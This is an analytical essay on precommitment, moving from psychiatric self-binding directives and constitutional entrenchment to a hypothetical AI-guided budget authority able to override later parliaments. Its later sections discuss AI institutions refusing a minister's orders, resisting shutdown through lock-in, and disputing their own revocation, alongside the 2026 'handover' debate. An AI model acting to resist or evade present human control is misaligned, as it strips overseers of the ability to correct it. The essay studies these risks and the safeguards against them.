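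Another explanation is that hardly anyone helps patients to write a self-binding directive. Professionals in the Dutch interview study often knew little about these directives, and some patients lacked the motivation or the insight into their illness to write one. Some interviewees also thought the directives added little to the other documents Dutch law provides for recording a patient's preferences.

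The same difficulties affect non-binding psychiatric advance directives. Braun and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of patients' views, and Schwarz and colleagues report that in 30 of them people had trouble completing a directive. Some did not know what to write, and some found it distressing to recall earlier compulsory treatment. In 35 of the studies there were problems with using the finished document, and in 25 of them professionals did not follow it. One patient with a crisis plan found, when it was needed, that the staff "didn't have a copy".

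Many clinicians are reluctant to use directives because they fear that patients will refuse all treatment in them. This fear seems mostly unfounded. In a review of 42 studies, also cited in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, Anne-Sophie Gaillard and colleagues found that only 0.3% of participants used a directive to refuse hospital admission under any circumstances. Clinicians also lack time, and health services rarely pay them for hours spent on a document that may never be needed.

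The best evidence that help matters comes from the Duke research by Swanson and colleagues. Of the patients offered a structured session with a trained facilitator, 61% went on to write a directive or name an agent, compared with 3% of those who received only written information. A difference that large suggests that many people who say they want a directive do want one, but don't manage to write it alone. It also suggests that the duty to offer help under section 44 of the Mental Health Act 2025 could matter more in practice than the document's lack of legal force, if English and Welsh health bodies take it seriously once it begins.

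It is also possible that fewer people want to bind themselves than the Bipolar UK survey suggests. Ticking a box in favour of a "self-binding statement" is easy, but signing one means planning one's own detention with a clinician, and some people who liked the idea will decide against it at that point. The system would then be working as intended, because the requirement to think carefully before signing is supposed to have this effect.

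The Dutch government blames the procedure, at least in part. It drafted a reform of its compulsory care laws and asked the Raad voor de rechtspraak, the council for the Dutch judiciary, for advice in March 2025. In *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the memorandum explaining the draft, ministers accept that the present procedures are too extensive and complex and take up time staff could spend with patients. The article-by-article notes, *Memorie van toelichting*, describe a shortened court procedure for self-binding directives and a power to give temporary compulsory care based on a directive before the court authorises it.

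If parliament passes the reform and authorisations rise well above three a month, the delay was probably deterring people who wanted early treatment. If the number barely changes after the reform, the more likely explanations are that patients still get too little help with writing directives, or that few of them want to be bound in this way.

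## Whether a people can bind its later majorities

A Dutch self-binding directive can be used to detain only the patient who wrote it, whereas a constitution binds people who never signed it, many of them born after its drafters died. Political theorists have nevertheless compared constitutions to Ulysses' ropes for centuries, and anyone who wants citizens to let an institution, guided by AI or not, overrule later majorities will probably make the same comparison.

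### The people as Ulysses

According to this theory, a people knows that it will sometimes panic or give in to temptation, so while it is calm it takes certain decisions away from future majorities. It does this by entrenchment, making a law harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote. Spinoza drew the analogy in the seventeenth century, as Elster recalls in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He wrote that kings usually tell their judges to apply the established laws even against the king's own later commands, just as Ulysses told his crew to ignore his.

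Elster had himself suggested in *Ulysses and the Sirens* that independent central banks and periodic elections could both be seen as precommitment. If voters could recall their representatives at any moment, policy would zigzag, so the electorate protects itself from its own impulsiveness by letting them serve a fixed term. Even then he was uneasy about later generations. Each generation wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors, and he thought none had a right to do so.

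Elster later decided that he had taken the analogy with Ulysses too seriously. In *Ulises revisitado*, an essay in self-criticism, he admits that no electorate ever gave up the power of recall in order to restrain itself, and that politicians' motives probably explain fixed terms better. He had confused what an institution does with why people created it. Fixed terms may well steady policy even if nobody chose them for that reason.

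The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip told Elster that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster finds this too extreme, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. In 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the French constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly remembered this, and its constitution of 1791 barred the king, who had no say in the clause, from bringing soldiers within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without the legislature's permission.

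A majority can use a constitution to bind other people. Elster imagines an assembly in which 51% of the members favour strong property rights but expect to be outnumbered soon. They write these rights into the constitution and require a 67% vote to remove them. The 51% give up nothing they want, but they bind the other 49% and everyone who comes later, rather as if a patient had written a directive committing his brother to hospital.

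Some cases look like self-binding. Elster counts among them the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. But this falls short of Ulysses' ropes, because almost nothing outside a society can hold it. Someone who inherits a fortune can put it into a certificate he cannot cash for a year, whereas a country relies on its own officials to enforce its constitution. Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, also thought that tight restraints could backfire. He compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up, in case the ropes enraged them.

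Elster's other reason for retreating was that society has "neither an ego nor an id". When P is well, he can plan for his whole life, because it is his life whether he is well or ill. No group of citizens has a similar claim to plan for the rest.

### Rules that make decisions possible

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) defends constitutional precommitment without assuming that anyone will become irrational. He asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a constitutional convention that pre-empts later consent. He answers that later generations need inherited rules to decide anything at all. Before people can vote on a tax, they must know who may vote, how to count the votes and what share wins. If the losers could reopen those questions every time, no vote would settle anything. Holmes compares constitutional rules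 to grammar, which restricts how people speak but also enables them to say things.

He later turned this argument against the comparison with Ulysses. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (Holmes, 2012), he points out that Ulysses could give orders before his crew tied him up. A scattered population cannot give orders until some rule determines what counts as its decision, so it cannot have chosen its first constitution the way Ulysses chose the ropes. Even majority rule has to be in place before a majority can adopt anything. Small elites can write constitutions because they are already organised, and they sometimes have their own reasons to accept limits. For example, a government that credibly commits to repaying its debts can borrow at lower interest than one free to default.

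Holmes is surely right that a people needs some settled procedure, but this doesn't show that the procedure must be hard to change. Elster notes that New Zealand can amend its constitution as easily as it passes ordinary laws, and New Zealanders still seem able to govern themselves. Holmes's argument also applies less well to clauses that forbid particular results. A defender could reply that free speech is part of the procedure, because voters cannot decide sensibly if they cannot hear one another. That seems right for speech and the vote, but less plausible for property rights or a balanced budget.

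### Good-faith disagreement

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron built his reply on this gap, in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), and later work. In outline:

1. Settling a procedure differs from excluding an outcome, and only excluding an outcome is precommitment of Ulysses' kind.
2. Excluding an outcome protects a people's own considered view only if those who would later choose that outcome have impaired judgement. Later citizens usually disagree in good faith and are not in a frenzy.
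3. Those who enforce the exclusion must simply carry out an instruction, as the ropes and the crew did. A court applying a disputed clause exercises its own judgement.
4. So when a court strikes down a later majority's law, the people is not governing itself through an earlier commitment.

Suppose a constitution protects freedom of speech, and fifty years later parliament caps spending on election advertising. Supporters say the cap stops rich people from drowning out everyone else. Opponents say reaching an audience costs money, so the cap is a form of censorship. Both sides have thought about it and believe they are honouring the clause, whose drafters never considered the question. If a court then strikes down the cap by five votes to four, the dispute has still been settled by majority vote, but by nine unelected judges instead of parliament.

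Pelc (2026) opens *Ulysses Unbound* by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one who begs for release. In Homer, they can trust the first because the Sirens' song has overcome the second. In psychiatry, an assessment of capacity is supposed to settle the question. Nobody can assess the capacity of a parliament, and two majorities that disagree fifty years apart may both be lucid.

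Waldron accepts that whole societies can panic. But panics pass, so a compulsory delay would deal with them without giving a court the last word. Norway imposes such a delay on constitutional amendments, which must be proposed in one parliament and adopted in a later one. Waldron also dislikes the assumption that one's fellow citizens are predators who will crush minorities as soon as they have the votes.

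His argument about judgement uses the example of a drinker who gives a friend his car keys and tells her not to return them that night. Then the drinker's child falls ill, and everyone else at the party is drunk or has no licence. The friend can follow her instructions, which may no longer make sense, or use her own judgement and return the keys. A court applying a phrase like "freedom of speech" is usually in the friend's position, because the phrase doesn't specify what the court should do. P's psychiatrist has to use judgement too, but P can leave less to it by listing the signs of an episode.

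Waldron called people who accept the Ulysses comparison idiots, and Waluchow (2005) defends it in *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends*. On this account, a charter of rights grows like a tree. Courts develop its meaning case by case, much as they develop the common law, so people can adopt one without being sure that their present understanding of each right is correct. They may know that their own reasoning can go wrong, and welcome review by a body less exposed to the same hazards. This answers the charge of arrogance well, but it gives up the fixed instruction that made the crew mere instruments of Ulysses' will, so it doesn't help much against the objection that judges use their own judgement.

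### Kis's defence

In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the Hungarian philosopher János Kis gives the most systematic answer to Waldron. He accepts Waldron's factual claims that later citizens disagree in good faith and that judges exercise their own judgement. But he rejects the two conditions Waldron sets for binding a later majority, that its judgement be impaired and that those who enforce the binding follow exact instructions.

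He first shows that Waldron's argument would condemn parliaments too. Members of parliament are a tiny fraction of the people, they vote as they think best, and most citizens may disagree with what they decide. Rousseau concluded that a people ruled by representatives had enslaved itself. Waldron defends elected parliaments, so he needs a less demanding idea of self-government, and that idea might allow for courts as well.

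Kis proposes that a people can hand certain decisions to a body more likely to get them right, provided the people keeps some control over that body. His proposal also blurs Waldron's distinction between settling a procedure and excluding an outcome, because choosing the more reliable procedure is a way of excluding bad decisions, even if nobody can list them beforehand.

People who disagree about the right answers may still agree on which procedure is more reliable, by looking at what the participants know and what incentives they have. Condorcet's jury theorem is a famous argument for letting everybody vote. Suppose each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options. The majority among 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and among 1,001 it is right more than 99.9% of the time. Kis objects that each voter's chance of being right does not stay fixed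 as the group grows. Learning about an issue takes time, and in a large electorate one well-informed vote almost never changes the result, so voters sensibly spend their time on other things. If their ignorance is systematic and each voter's chance falls to 45%, the majority among 1,001 is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. A member of parliament has more reason to learn about an issue, because theirs is one vote in a few hundred, and has the staff and time to do so.

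Members of parliament want to be re-elected, so a party may knowingly defer to a mistake that many voters share, perhaps because it believes its rivals would do more harm in office. Kis thinks a country can usually tolerate this in matters of policy, but not when the mistake takes away some citizens' equal standing. Judges do not face this temptation to defer to voters, and a single person can take a case to court however few votes her group has.

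Parliament can check judges after they have ruled, by amending the constitution to override their decision. Kis wants amendment to be difficult but possible for a broad and lasting coalition. In the meantime, an ordinary majority can pass a revised version of the law and make the court reconsider the question.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that only a foreseeable frenzy could justify binding a majority. But as Kis acknowledges, it still needs evidence, from many countries and over long periods, that courts make better decisions about rights. Waldron considers the evidence inconclusive, and citizens who disagree about rights will also disagree about which rulings count as successes. Waldron also rejects the idea that the power to amend the constitution makes up for what courts do. If amendment takes a supermajority, the court's reading has an advantage over its critics' reading,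 and the critics can fairly ask what justifies it.

The defence also has a drawback, because it makes the authority of Kis's judges depend largely on their being better placed than parliament to decide. Ulysses' crew did not need to be wiser than he was, since their authority came from his instructions. If the judges turned out to be no better than parliament, the fact that an earlier majority had chosen them would do little to justify their authority.

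### The dead and the living

Even if a people can bind itself, those who agreed to be bound eventually die. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that each generation may use it but does not own it. He thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because by then, according to the mortality tables he used, most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead. Two years later, in *Rights of Man*, Thomas Paine attacked the presumption of "governing beyond the grave". He was answering Edmund Burke, who held that an English parliament of a century earlier had bound posterity to its settlement of the crown.

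A simple model shows how quickly the problem grows. Assume that:

- 60% of the electorate authorise a rule and 40% oppose it;
- each year 2% of voters die or leave, and new voters replace them;
- supporters and opponents leave at the same rate, and none of them changes sides.

After *t* years, the original supporters' share of the electorate is 0.6 × 0.98^*t*.

| Years since the vote | Original supporters | Original opponents | Voters who joined later |
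|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 10 | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 20 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 50 | 22% | 15% | 64% |

The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Those who authorised the rule stop being a majority after just over nine years. Over long periods the model overstates their share, because real voters do not leave at a constant rate. After 77 years it still puts them at about 13% of the electorate, although the youngest would be in their nineties.

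The table shows how many voters consented, not how many now approve. If later voters like the rule as much as the founders did, it keeps its 60% support indefinitely, and the only objection is that nobody asked them. The case is harder if 70% of those who join later oppose the rule. Opponents then become a majority after about 20 years and can repeal it if a simple majority is enough. If repeal takes two-thirds, they have to wait until about year 109. For nearly ninety years, most voters would oppose the rule and still have to obey it, and their failure to repeal it would not mean that they consented.

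One answer to Jefferson is that a people lasts longer than its members. Ronald Dworkin compared citizens to members of a team, who share in its victories and defeats even if they made no difference to the result. On this view, today's Canadians belong to the people that adopted Canada's constitution. Waldron thinks this strains the ideas of self and agency that made precommitment attractive. The argument also justifies too much, since it would let any past majority call its wishes everybody's.

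The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a better answer, which Waluchow quotes with approval. Raz argues that old constitutions are valid because a country's practices incorporate them, as long as they stay within moral limits, and that their authority does not come from their authors. A person can accept the rules of a parliament older than she is for much the same reason that she accepts the rules of the road. But this defence drops the claim that anyone bound themselves, so it cannot be combined with an appeal to Ulysses.

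Jefferson's solution was to make each generation choose again. Elster found a few similar attempts. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for an elected Council of Censors every seven years, which could call a convention to amend it. Poland's constitution of 1791 provided for a special assembly every 25 years, but the constitution lasted only two years. Periodic review would limit how long a dissatisfied majority had to wait, but it would also give up some protection, because a review might fall during the kind of panic the constitution was meant to withstand.

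### A central bank, a court and article 79(3)

How much of this matters in practice depends on what a later majority must do to free itself. Suppose 55% of a country's legislators want to undo one of these three arrangements.

| Device | What it takes to undo it | Result with 55% of legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Independent central bank under ordinary law | A new statute | They can end its independence |
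| Constitutional court, where amendment takes two-thirds | A constitutional amendment | The court's ruling stands, but they can pass a revised law |
| Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution | No amendment is allowed | The clause stands, and would with 90% |

Governments are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for afterwards, which is the kind of reversal Strotz described. An independent central bank takes the decision away from them. In most countries, Elster notes, the bank's position depends on ordinary law, so parliament can take back control. But it would have to do so in public, and debating a bill takes longer than instructing the bank's governor. This fits Waldron's suggestion that delay is enough to deal with temptation. Central bankers exercise a great deal of judgement, but only as long as the current majority allows it. The European Central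 Bank's independence is harder to undo because it rests on a treaty that can be changed only if all the member states agree.

Constitutional courts vary much more than the table suggests. Waluchow describes two of the weaker kinds. New Zealand's judges cannot refuse to apply a law because it conflicts with the bill of rights. Canada's legislatures can keep a law in force despite some Charter rights, but the override lapses after five years unless they renew it. Dixon argues that even people who accept Waldron's argument should distinguish this weak review from the strong American kind. The Canadian rule also partly meets Jefferson's objection, since legislators have to vote again to keep the override, usually after an election.

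Even a strong court may not bind a parliament that can amend the constitution. The parliaments of India and Austria have regularly responded to court rulings by doing so, a practice Elster regards as lawful but contrary to the spirit of constitutional government. Hungary's court, his example of real self-binding, did not constrain parliament for long either. Changing the constitution required two-thirds of parliament, but this did not ensure the support of two-thirds of the people. In 2010 an alliance led by the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats with just over half the vote. It cut back the court's powers and then replaced the constitution.

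Courts can also become harder to overrule than anyone planned. In 1973 India's supreme court held that no amendment may destroy the "basic structure" of the constitution, a limit the text does not mention. The judges thus took the power to block amendments, though no majority had explicitly given it to them.

Germany's 1949 constitution contains such a limit. Article 79(3) forbids amendments affecting the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in making federal law, or the principles in articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaches it. Elster notes that article 79 does not list itself among the protected provisions. In theory a two-thirds majority could first repeal the ban and then amend whatever it liked, although most German lawyers think this would be unlawful.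 Article 146 also allows the German people to replace the constitution by a free decision, but lawyers disagree about whether the ban would limit them even then.

By Kis's standard, article 79(3) goes too far, because parliament has no lawful way to overrule the court on the matters it covers, however broad and lasting the opposition. Holmes's argument supports part of the article. A majority that abolished elections would take away the next majority's power to decide, so forbidding this protects later citizens as much as it binds them. That argument does not extend to the division into states. Germans might one day want a single national government for sensible reasons, but even 90% of their representatives could not amend the constitution to give them one.

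## An AI-guided institution authorised in advance to override majorities

A country that binds itself through courts or a central bank relies on its own officials to keep it bound. Judges retire, governments appoint new central bank governors, and other officials have to carry out what judges and governors decide. AI systems might one day do much of this work.

Suppose citizens vote, under stated rules, to let an AI-guided institution set aside decisions by later majorities in one named domain. An AI-guided institution is a public body that bases its findings or decisions mainly on the output of AI systems, and the power the citizens give it is a pre-authorised override. Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for this, though some proposals come close. The example below is invented, with enough detail to compare it with P's directive.

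Imagine a country with a national income of €1,000 billion, whose governments tend to borrow heavily before elections. Its citizens vote to limit new central government borrowing to 3% of national income a year, or €30 billion, for the next 15 years. They put an AI-guided budget authority in charge of the limit.

### The seven parts of the grant

The grant of authority has to settle seven things in advance. Any left open will have to be settled later, probably during a dispute over money.

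| Part | In the borrowing example | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | Citizens in a referendum, if 60% of those voting agree | Two successive parliaments |
| Domain | New central government borrowing above 3% of national income | All public debt, including that of regions and state-owned companies |
| Activation condition | A forecast that parliament's budget will break the limit, except in wartime or a deep recession | Final accounts showing that the government broke it |
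| What the AI does | Decides whether the budget breaks the limit | Detects possible breaches, or recommends a ruling to a human board |
| Who carries out the decision | Officials at the government's debt office | The software that runs the bond auctions |
| How long it lasts | 15 years, unless citizens vote to renew it | Until somebody revokes it |
| How to revoke it | A new referendum in which 60% agree | A simple majority in parliament |

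Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe an authority's scope as its powers, the domains it governs and any outside constraints on it. An authority that governs only borrowing would still affect taxes and spending. If parliament cannot borrow another €20 billion for housing, it has to raise taxes, cut something else or leave the houses unbuilt. A state-owned railway could also borrow the money with a government guarantee, and the authority would have to judge whether that counts as government borrowing.

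The activation condition raises the same difficulty as the first week of P's episodes. If the authority waits for the final accounts, it will know whether the government broke the limit, but the money will already be spent. If it acts on a forecast, it can stop the borrowing in time but will sometimes be wrong. Suppose its forecasts are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that about two-thirds of the forecasts fall within a point of the truth. The table shows how often it would step in under a strict rule and a lenient one.

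| What the government would really borrow | Chance of intervention if the authority acts on any forecast above 3% | Chance if it acts only on forecasts above 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (within the limit) | 31% | 7% |
| 3.5% | 69% | 31% |
| 5% | 98% | 84% |

A careful government that borrowed 2.5% every year would face a mistaken intervention in four or five of the 15 years under the strict rule, and in about one under the lenient rule. But the lenient rule would miss more than two-thirds of the budgets that exceed the limit by half a point. Better forecasts would reduce both problems. If AI halved the typical forecast error, the strict rule would wrongly stop the careful government in 16% of years instead of 31%.

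The AI's role can be larger or smaller. If it only detects possible breaches, a human board investigates and rules on each one. If it recommends a ruling, the board can still refuse, although a board that has accepted 200 recommendations in a row may have stopped checking them. In the example, the AI's finding has legal effect without anyone's approval.

Arguably, the institution that makes that finding should not also enforce it. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for advanced AI, draws on Polybius's account of the Roman Republic to argue that constitutions work by dividing power and deterring its abuse. A budget authority that both declares a breach and controls the bond auctions would hold undivided power over borrowing. If it has to act through the debt office, officials there have at least a chance to notice an absurd finding.

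The 15-year term limits how long the grant can outlast the people who made it. Under the earlier model's assumptions, the grant's original supporters would make up 49% of the electorate after ten years and 44% when it expires.

The revocation rule largely determines whether the arrangement overrides anyone. A self-binding directive would be useless if P could cancel it during an episode. If a simple majority in parliament could revoke the grant on the day it applied, the authority could do little more than slow parliament down. If half the voters in a new referendum could revoke it, the authority could override parliament but not the people. Under the 60% rule, the authority could also override a majority of voters, because a 55% vote to revoke the grant would fail.

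In 2009 Germany wrote a "debt brake" into its constitution, which takes two-thirds of both houses to amend. After the election of February 2025, the parties that wanted to borrow more for defence and infrastructure could not count on two-thirds of the new Bundestag, the lower house, so they recalled the outgoing one, where they still had the votes, and amended the constitution the following month. The budget authority's drafters would have to decide whether to allow that kind of manoeuvre.

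### Advice, delay and override

The same authority could have much weaker powers. Suppose that in year ten a coalition wins 110 of parliament's 200 seats after promising to build public housing. Its first budget would borrow €50 billion, or 5% of national income if the economy is still the same size. The authority forecasts a breach.

If citizens have given the institution only the power to advise, it publishes its forecast and reasoning, and the coalition can still pass the budget the same week. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility already plays a similar role using human forecasters. Such advice can matter even though ministers are free to ignore it. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without an accompanying forecast from the office. The government's borrowing costs jumped, partly because the forecast was missing, and within a month ministers had dropped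 most of the cuts.

With a power of delay, the authority lets the first €30 billion through and holds up the other €20 billion for six months, after which parliament votes again. A simple majority is still enough, so the plan survives unless at least ten of the 110 change their minds. This is close to Waldron's remedy for panics. The delay could matter a good deal if builders are waiting, but it can't stop a majority that still wants the plan six months later.

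With a binding override, parliament cannot borrow the extra €20 billion however often it votes to. The coalition can raise taxes, wait five years for the grant to expire, or call a referendum. The limit stays even if 55% vote in the referendum to end it. In that case, the authority has overruled both parliament and most of the people who voted, based on an earlier decision that only a minority of the electorate now supports.

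How much power the institution has can vary independently of what the AI does within it. An AI that makes every decision is fairly harmless if its decisions are published but not binding. If the AI only detects breaches and a human board issues binding overrides in response, the board is much like a constitutional court with unusually good analysts. The arrangement departs furthest from existing institutions when the AI makes a binding decision and software carries it out.

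### What AI would add to a court or a central bank

An AI-guided institution could monitor constantly, whereas a court usually has to wait until somebody brings a case. In early 2022 the German parliament moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. Opposition members challenged the transfer, but the Federal Constitutional Court did not strike it down until November 2023, by which time the government had built its plans around the money. An AI system that read every draft budget, loan agreement and guarantee could have raised the problem before parliament voted. It could also look for small evasions that nobody would think worth a lawsuit.

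AI could also apply the rule more consistently than judges, who can disagree about what a clause means. A single system could use one reading of "borrowing" for every ministry and government, but someone or something still has to choose that reading. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges because both extrapolate from the past, judges from precedents and models from training data. In a new case, several extrapolations can fit equally well, and the judge or model must then choose between them on grounds of value or principle.

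The guarantee to the railway might be such a case. An AI would still have to exercise the kind of judgement that Waldron objected to in courts, and its consistency could make a bad reading more harmful. Colleagues may outvote a mistaken judge, or a higher court may correct the ruling, but an AI would repeat its error in every budget until somebody found it.

The largest change would be that enforcement no longer depends on officials' willingness. In an ordinary country, a finance minister can order the head of the debt office to sell more bonds. If the head refuses and resigns, the minister can look for a successor who will obey. But if the auction software accepts only sales that the budget authority has cleared, the successor could not sell the extra bonds either. The coalition in year ten would have to find another way to borrow or get control of the software.

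This would protect the limit from a minister who wanted to ignore the law. It would also remove a safeguard that people seldom recognise. When almost everybody finds a rule hateful or absurd, officials tend to enforce it half-heartedly and then stop, whereas software would keep enforcing it.

### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people do. Such an institution would have to preserve information about its goals, pursue them competently and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

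Preserving the information is difficult. *AGI and lock in*, the shorter online version, points out that people once had to pass knowledge down by memory, which corrupted it. Writing was a great improvement but conveys relatively little, whereas AGI would make it possible to preserve entire minds. In the borrowing example, a written clause leaves later readers to argue about what the voters meant. An AI system with a detailed record of the original debate could answer questions about the railway in year 14 just as it would have in year one.

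A written goal also needs people to carry it out, and in a human institution those people grow old and their successors may have other ideas. Finnveden and colleagues list ageing and death among the past sources of instability, along with foreign intervention, internal rebellion, and technological or social changes that favour new values. An AI workforce could copy itself instead of training successors, and its members would not rebel if their designers had succeeded in giving them stable goals. That condition is demanding, because present methods of shaping an AI's goals are imperfect.

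An institution that could last millions of years would have to defend itself against every outside threat, whereas the army could shut down a national budget authority in an afternoon, as could anyone able to cut its electricity. But the same mechanisms could make a 15-year grant hard to end on time. The expiry date offers little protection if the software that checks borrowing also determines whether the grant has expired. The right to revoke the grant also offers little protection if the authority can dispute the referendum result.

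The drafters could reduce this risk by keeping the means of ending the grant outside the authority's control. They could make its access to the auction system lapse automatically after 15 years, have an independent electoral commission certify any referendum, and require the debt office to practise running auctions by hand. But each safeguard would sacrifice some of what AI added. If the debt office can run auctions by hand, for example, a minister might order it to do so before the grant expires.

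Finnveden and colleagues think stable institutions could pursue almost any set of values, so an institution's durability is no evidence that its aims are good. For example, a 3% limit would be just as hard to remove if the right figure turned out to be 6%.

### Neighbouring proposals

*Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a short online post, uses the image of Ulysses for a different purpose. It compares AI to the Sirens' song because AI offers extraordinary rewards but carries existential risk, and it proposes that people choose their limits while they still can. A treaty against training very powerful systems would be such a pact. AI is the temptation in this pact, whereas in the borrowing example it takes the place of the crew. Human inspectors could enforce the treaty without giving any AI authority over a parliament.

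Public votes on the principles that AI systems should follow also differ from the borrowing example, because the public instructs AI rather than letting an AI restrict parliament. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a global consultation in three tiers. AI models would first question huge numbers of people online and draft a statement of what they want AI to do and never do. People would then discuss the draft online, and citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, could later amend or replace it. Courts could not enforce the resulting "constitution", but it would gain influence over time, much as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

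Ovadya and colleagues distinguish levels at which an authority, such as an AI company or a government, can hand decisions to a democratic process. At a low level, the public's conclusions only inform the authority. Higher up, they take effect unless the authority vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand, and above that they are binding, perhaps for only two years. At the next level, the authority commits itself in advance to start a binding public process whenever a stated condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model. Much like the budget authority in the borrowing example, this arrangement has a domain, an activation condition and a time limit, but it moves power towards the public rather than away from it.

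Under their framework, a more binding process can also commit everyone to a poor decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. This might happen with a budget referendum held in the month after a debt crisis.

Academic work on AI and democracy more often treats AI as an aid to human decisions. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters on subjects such as fairer voting methods, fact-checking, and helping citizens turn their experience into arguments. An AI-guided authority would fit among these subjects only if it could advise but not override.

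"Handover" goes much further than the borrowing example. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes it as the idea that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. She complains that concrete accounts are hard to find and names *AI 2040*, a proposal by members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete. On her reading, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned with their interests, the essayist Scott Alexander would prefer to ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit", with no domain or end date specified.

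Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Alexander's five versions of handover as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first may be the nearest to a pre-authorised override, if its name refers to Turkey's army. The army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and several times removed elected governments that it thought had strayed. An AI in that role would let politicians govern until they crossed a fixed line. But Turkey never held a referendum on giving the army that role in a named domain for a set number of years, and the army decided for itself when politicians had crossed the line.

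### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry were already arguing publicly about handover when Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November 2026. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised what he called a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's report on the lecture, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said it existed because people in the industry "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

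A week later, the news site Axios presented the argument as a dispute between companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited sources who described a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

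Mills set these remarks beside recent statements by Anthropic's rivals, who had not named the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month.

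Amodei replied the same day, denying that he believed people should "surrender human free will" to AI and calling the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks desirable in many cases. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

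Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios, however, told Castro that it stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of the companies has a stable alternative to handover. The only alternative he knows of that is not at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI.

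The dispute was mostly about general authority over society, so the positions are harder to apply to a limited grant of power. Checking a budget against a 3% limit looks like a task in Amodei's sense, and it probably is one if the authority only publishes advice. But if its finding stops parliament from borrowing, the authority is taking part in governing, even though the arithmetic is the same.

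Amodei's appeal to democratic processes does not settle the matter either, because in year ten both the referendum that created the limit and the election that the housing coalition won count as legitimate democratic processes. Altman's wish for people to have agency over the future has the same problem, since the original voters exercised their agency by restricting what later voters could do.

### Whose control the AI would respect

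Several developers say they want people to stay in control of their systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control first. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight, Castro reports.

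A binding override would require an AI to resist a present majority. In year ten, for example, a finance minister backed by a majority of parliament might order the auction system to sell another €20 billion of bonds, exceeding the limit. If the system obeyed whoever was then in charge, the limit would fail the first time it was needed.

A defender of the budget authority could say that refusing the minister is a form of obedience, because the law ranks the referendum above the minister. People already build software that rejects payments without the right signatures, and nobody calls that a loss of human control. This is a fair answer as long as the system only declines to act. The minister can then ask officials to switch it off and sell the bonds by hand. Whether they agree will depend on their respect for the law, as it would without an AI.

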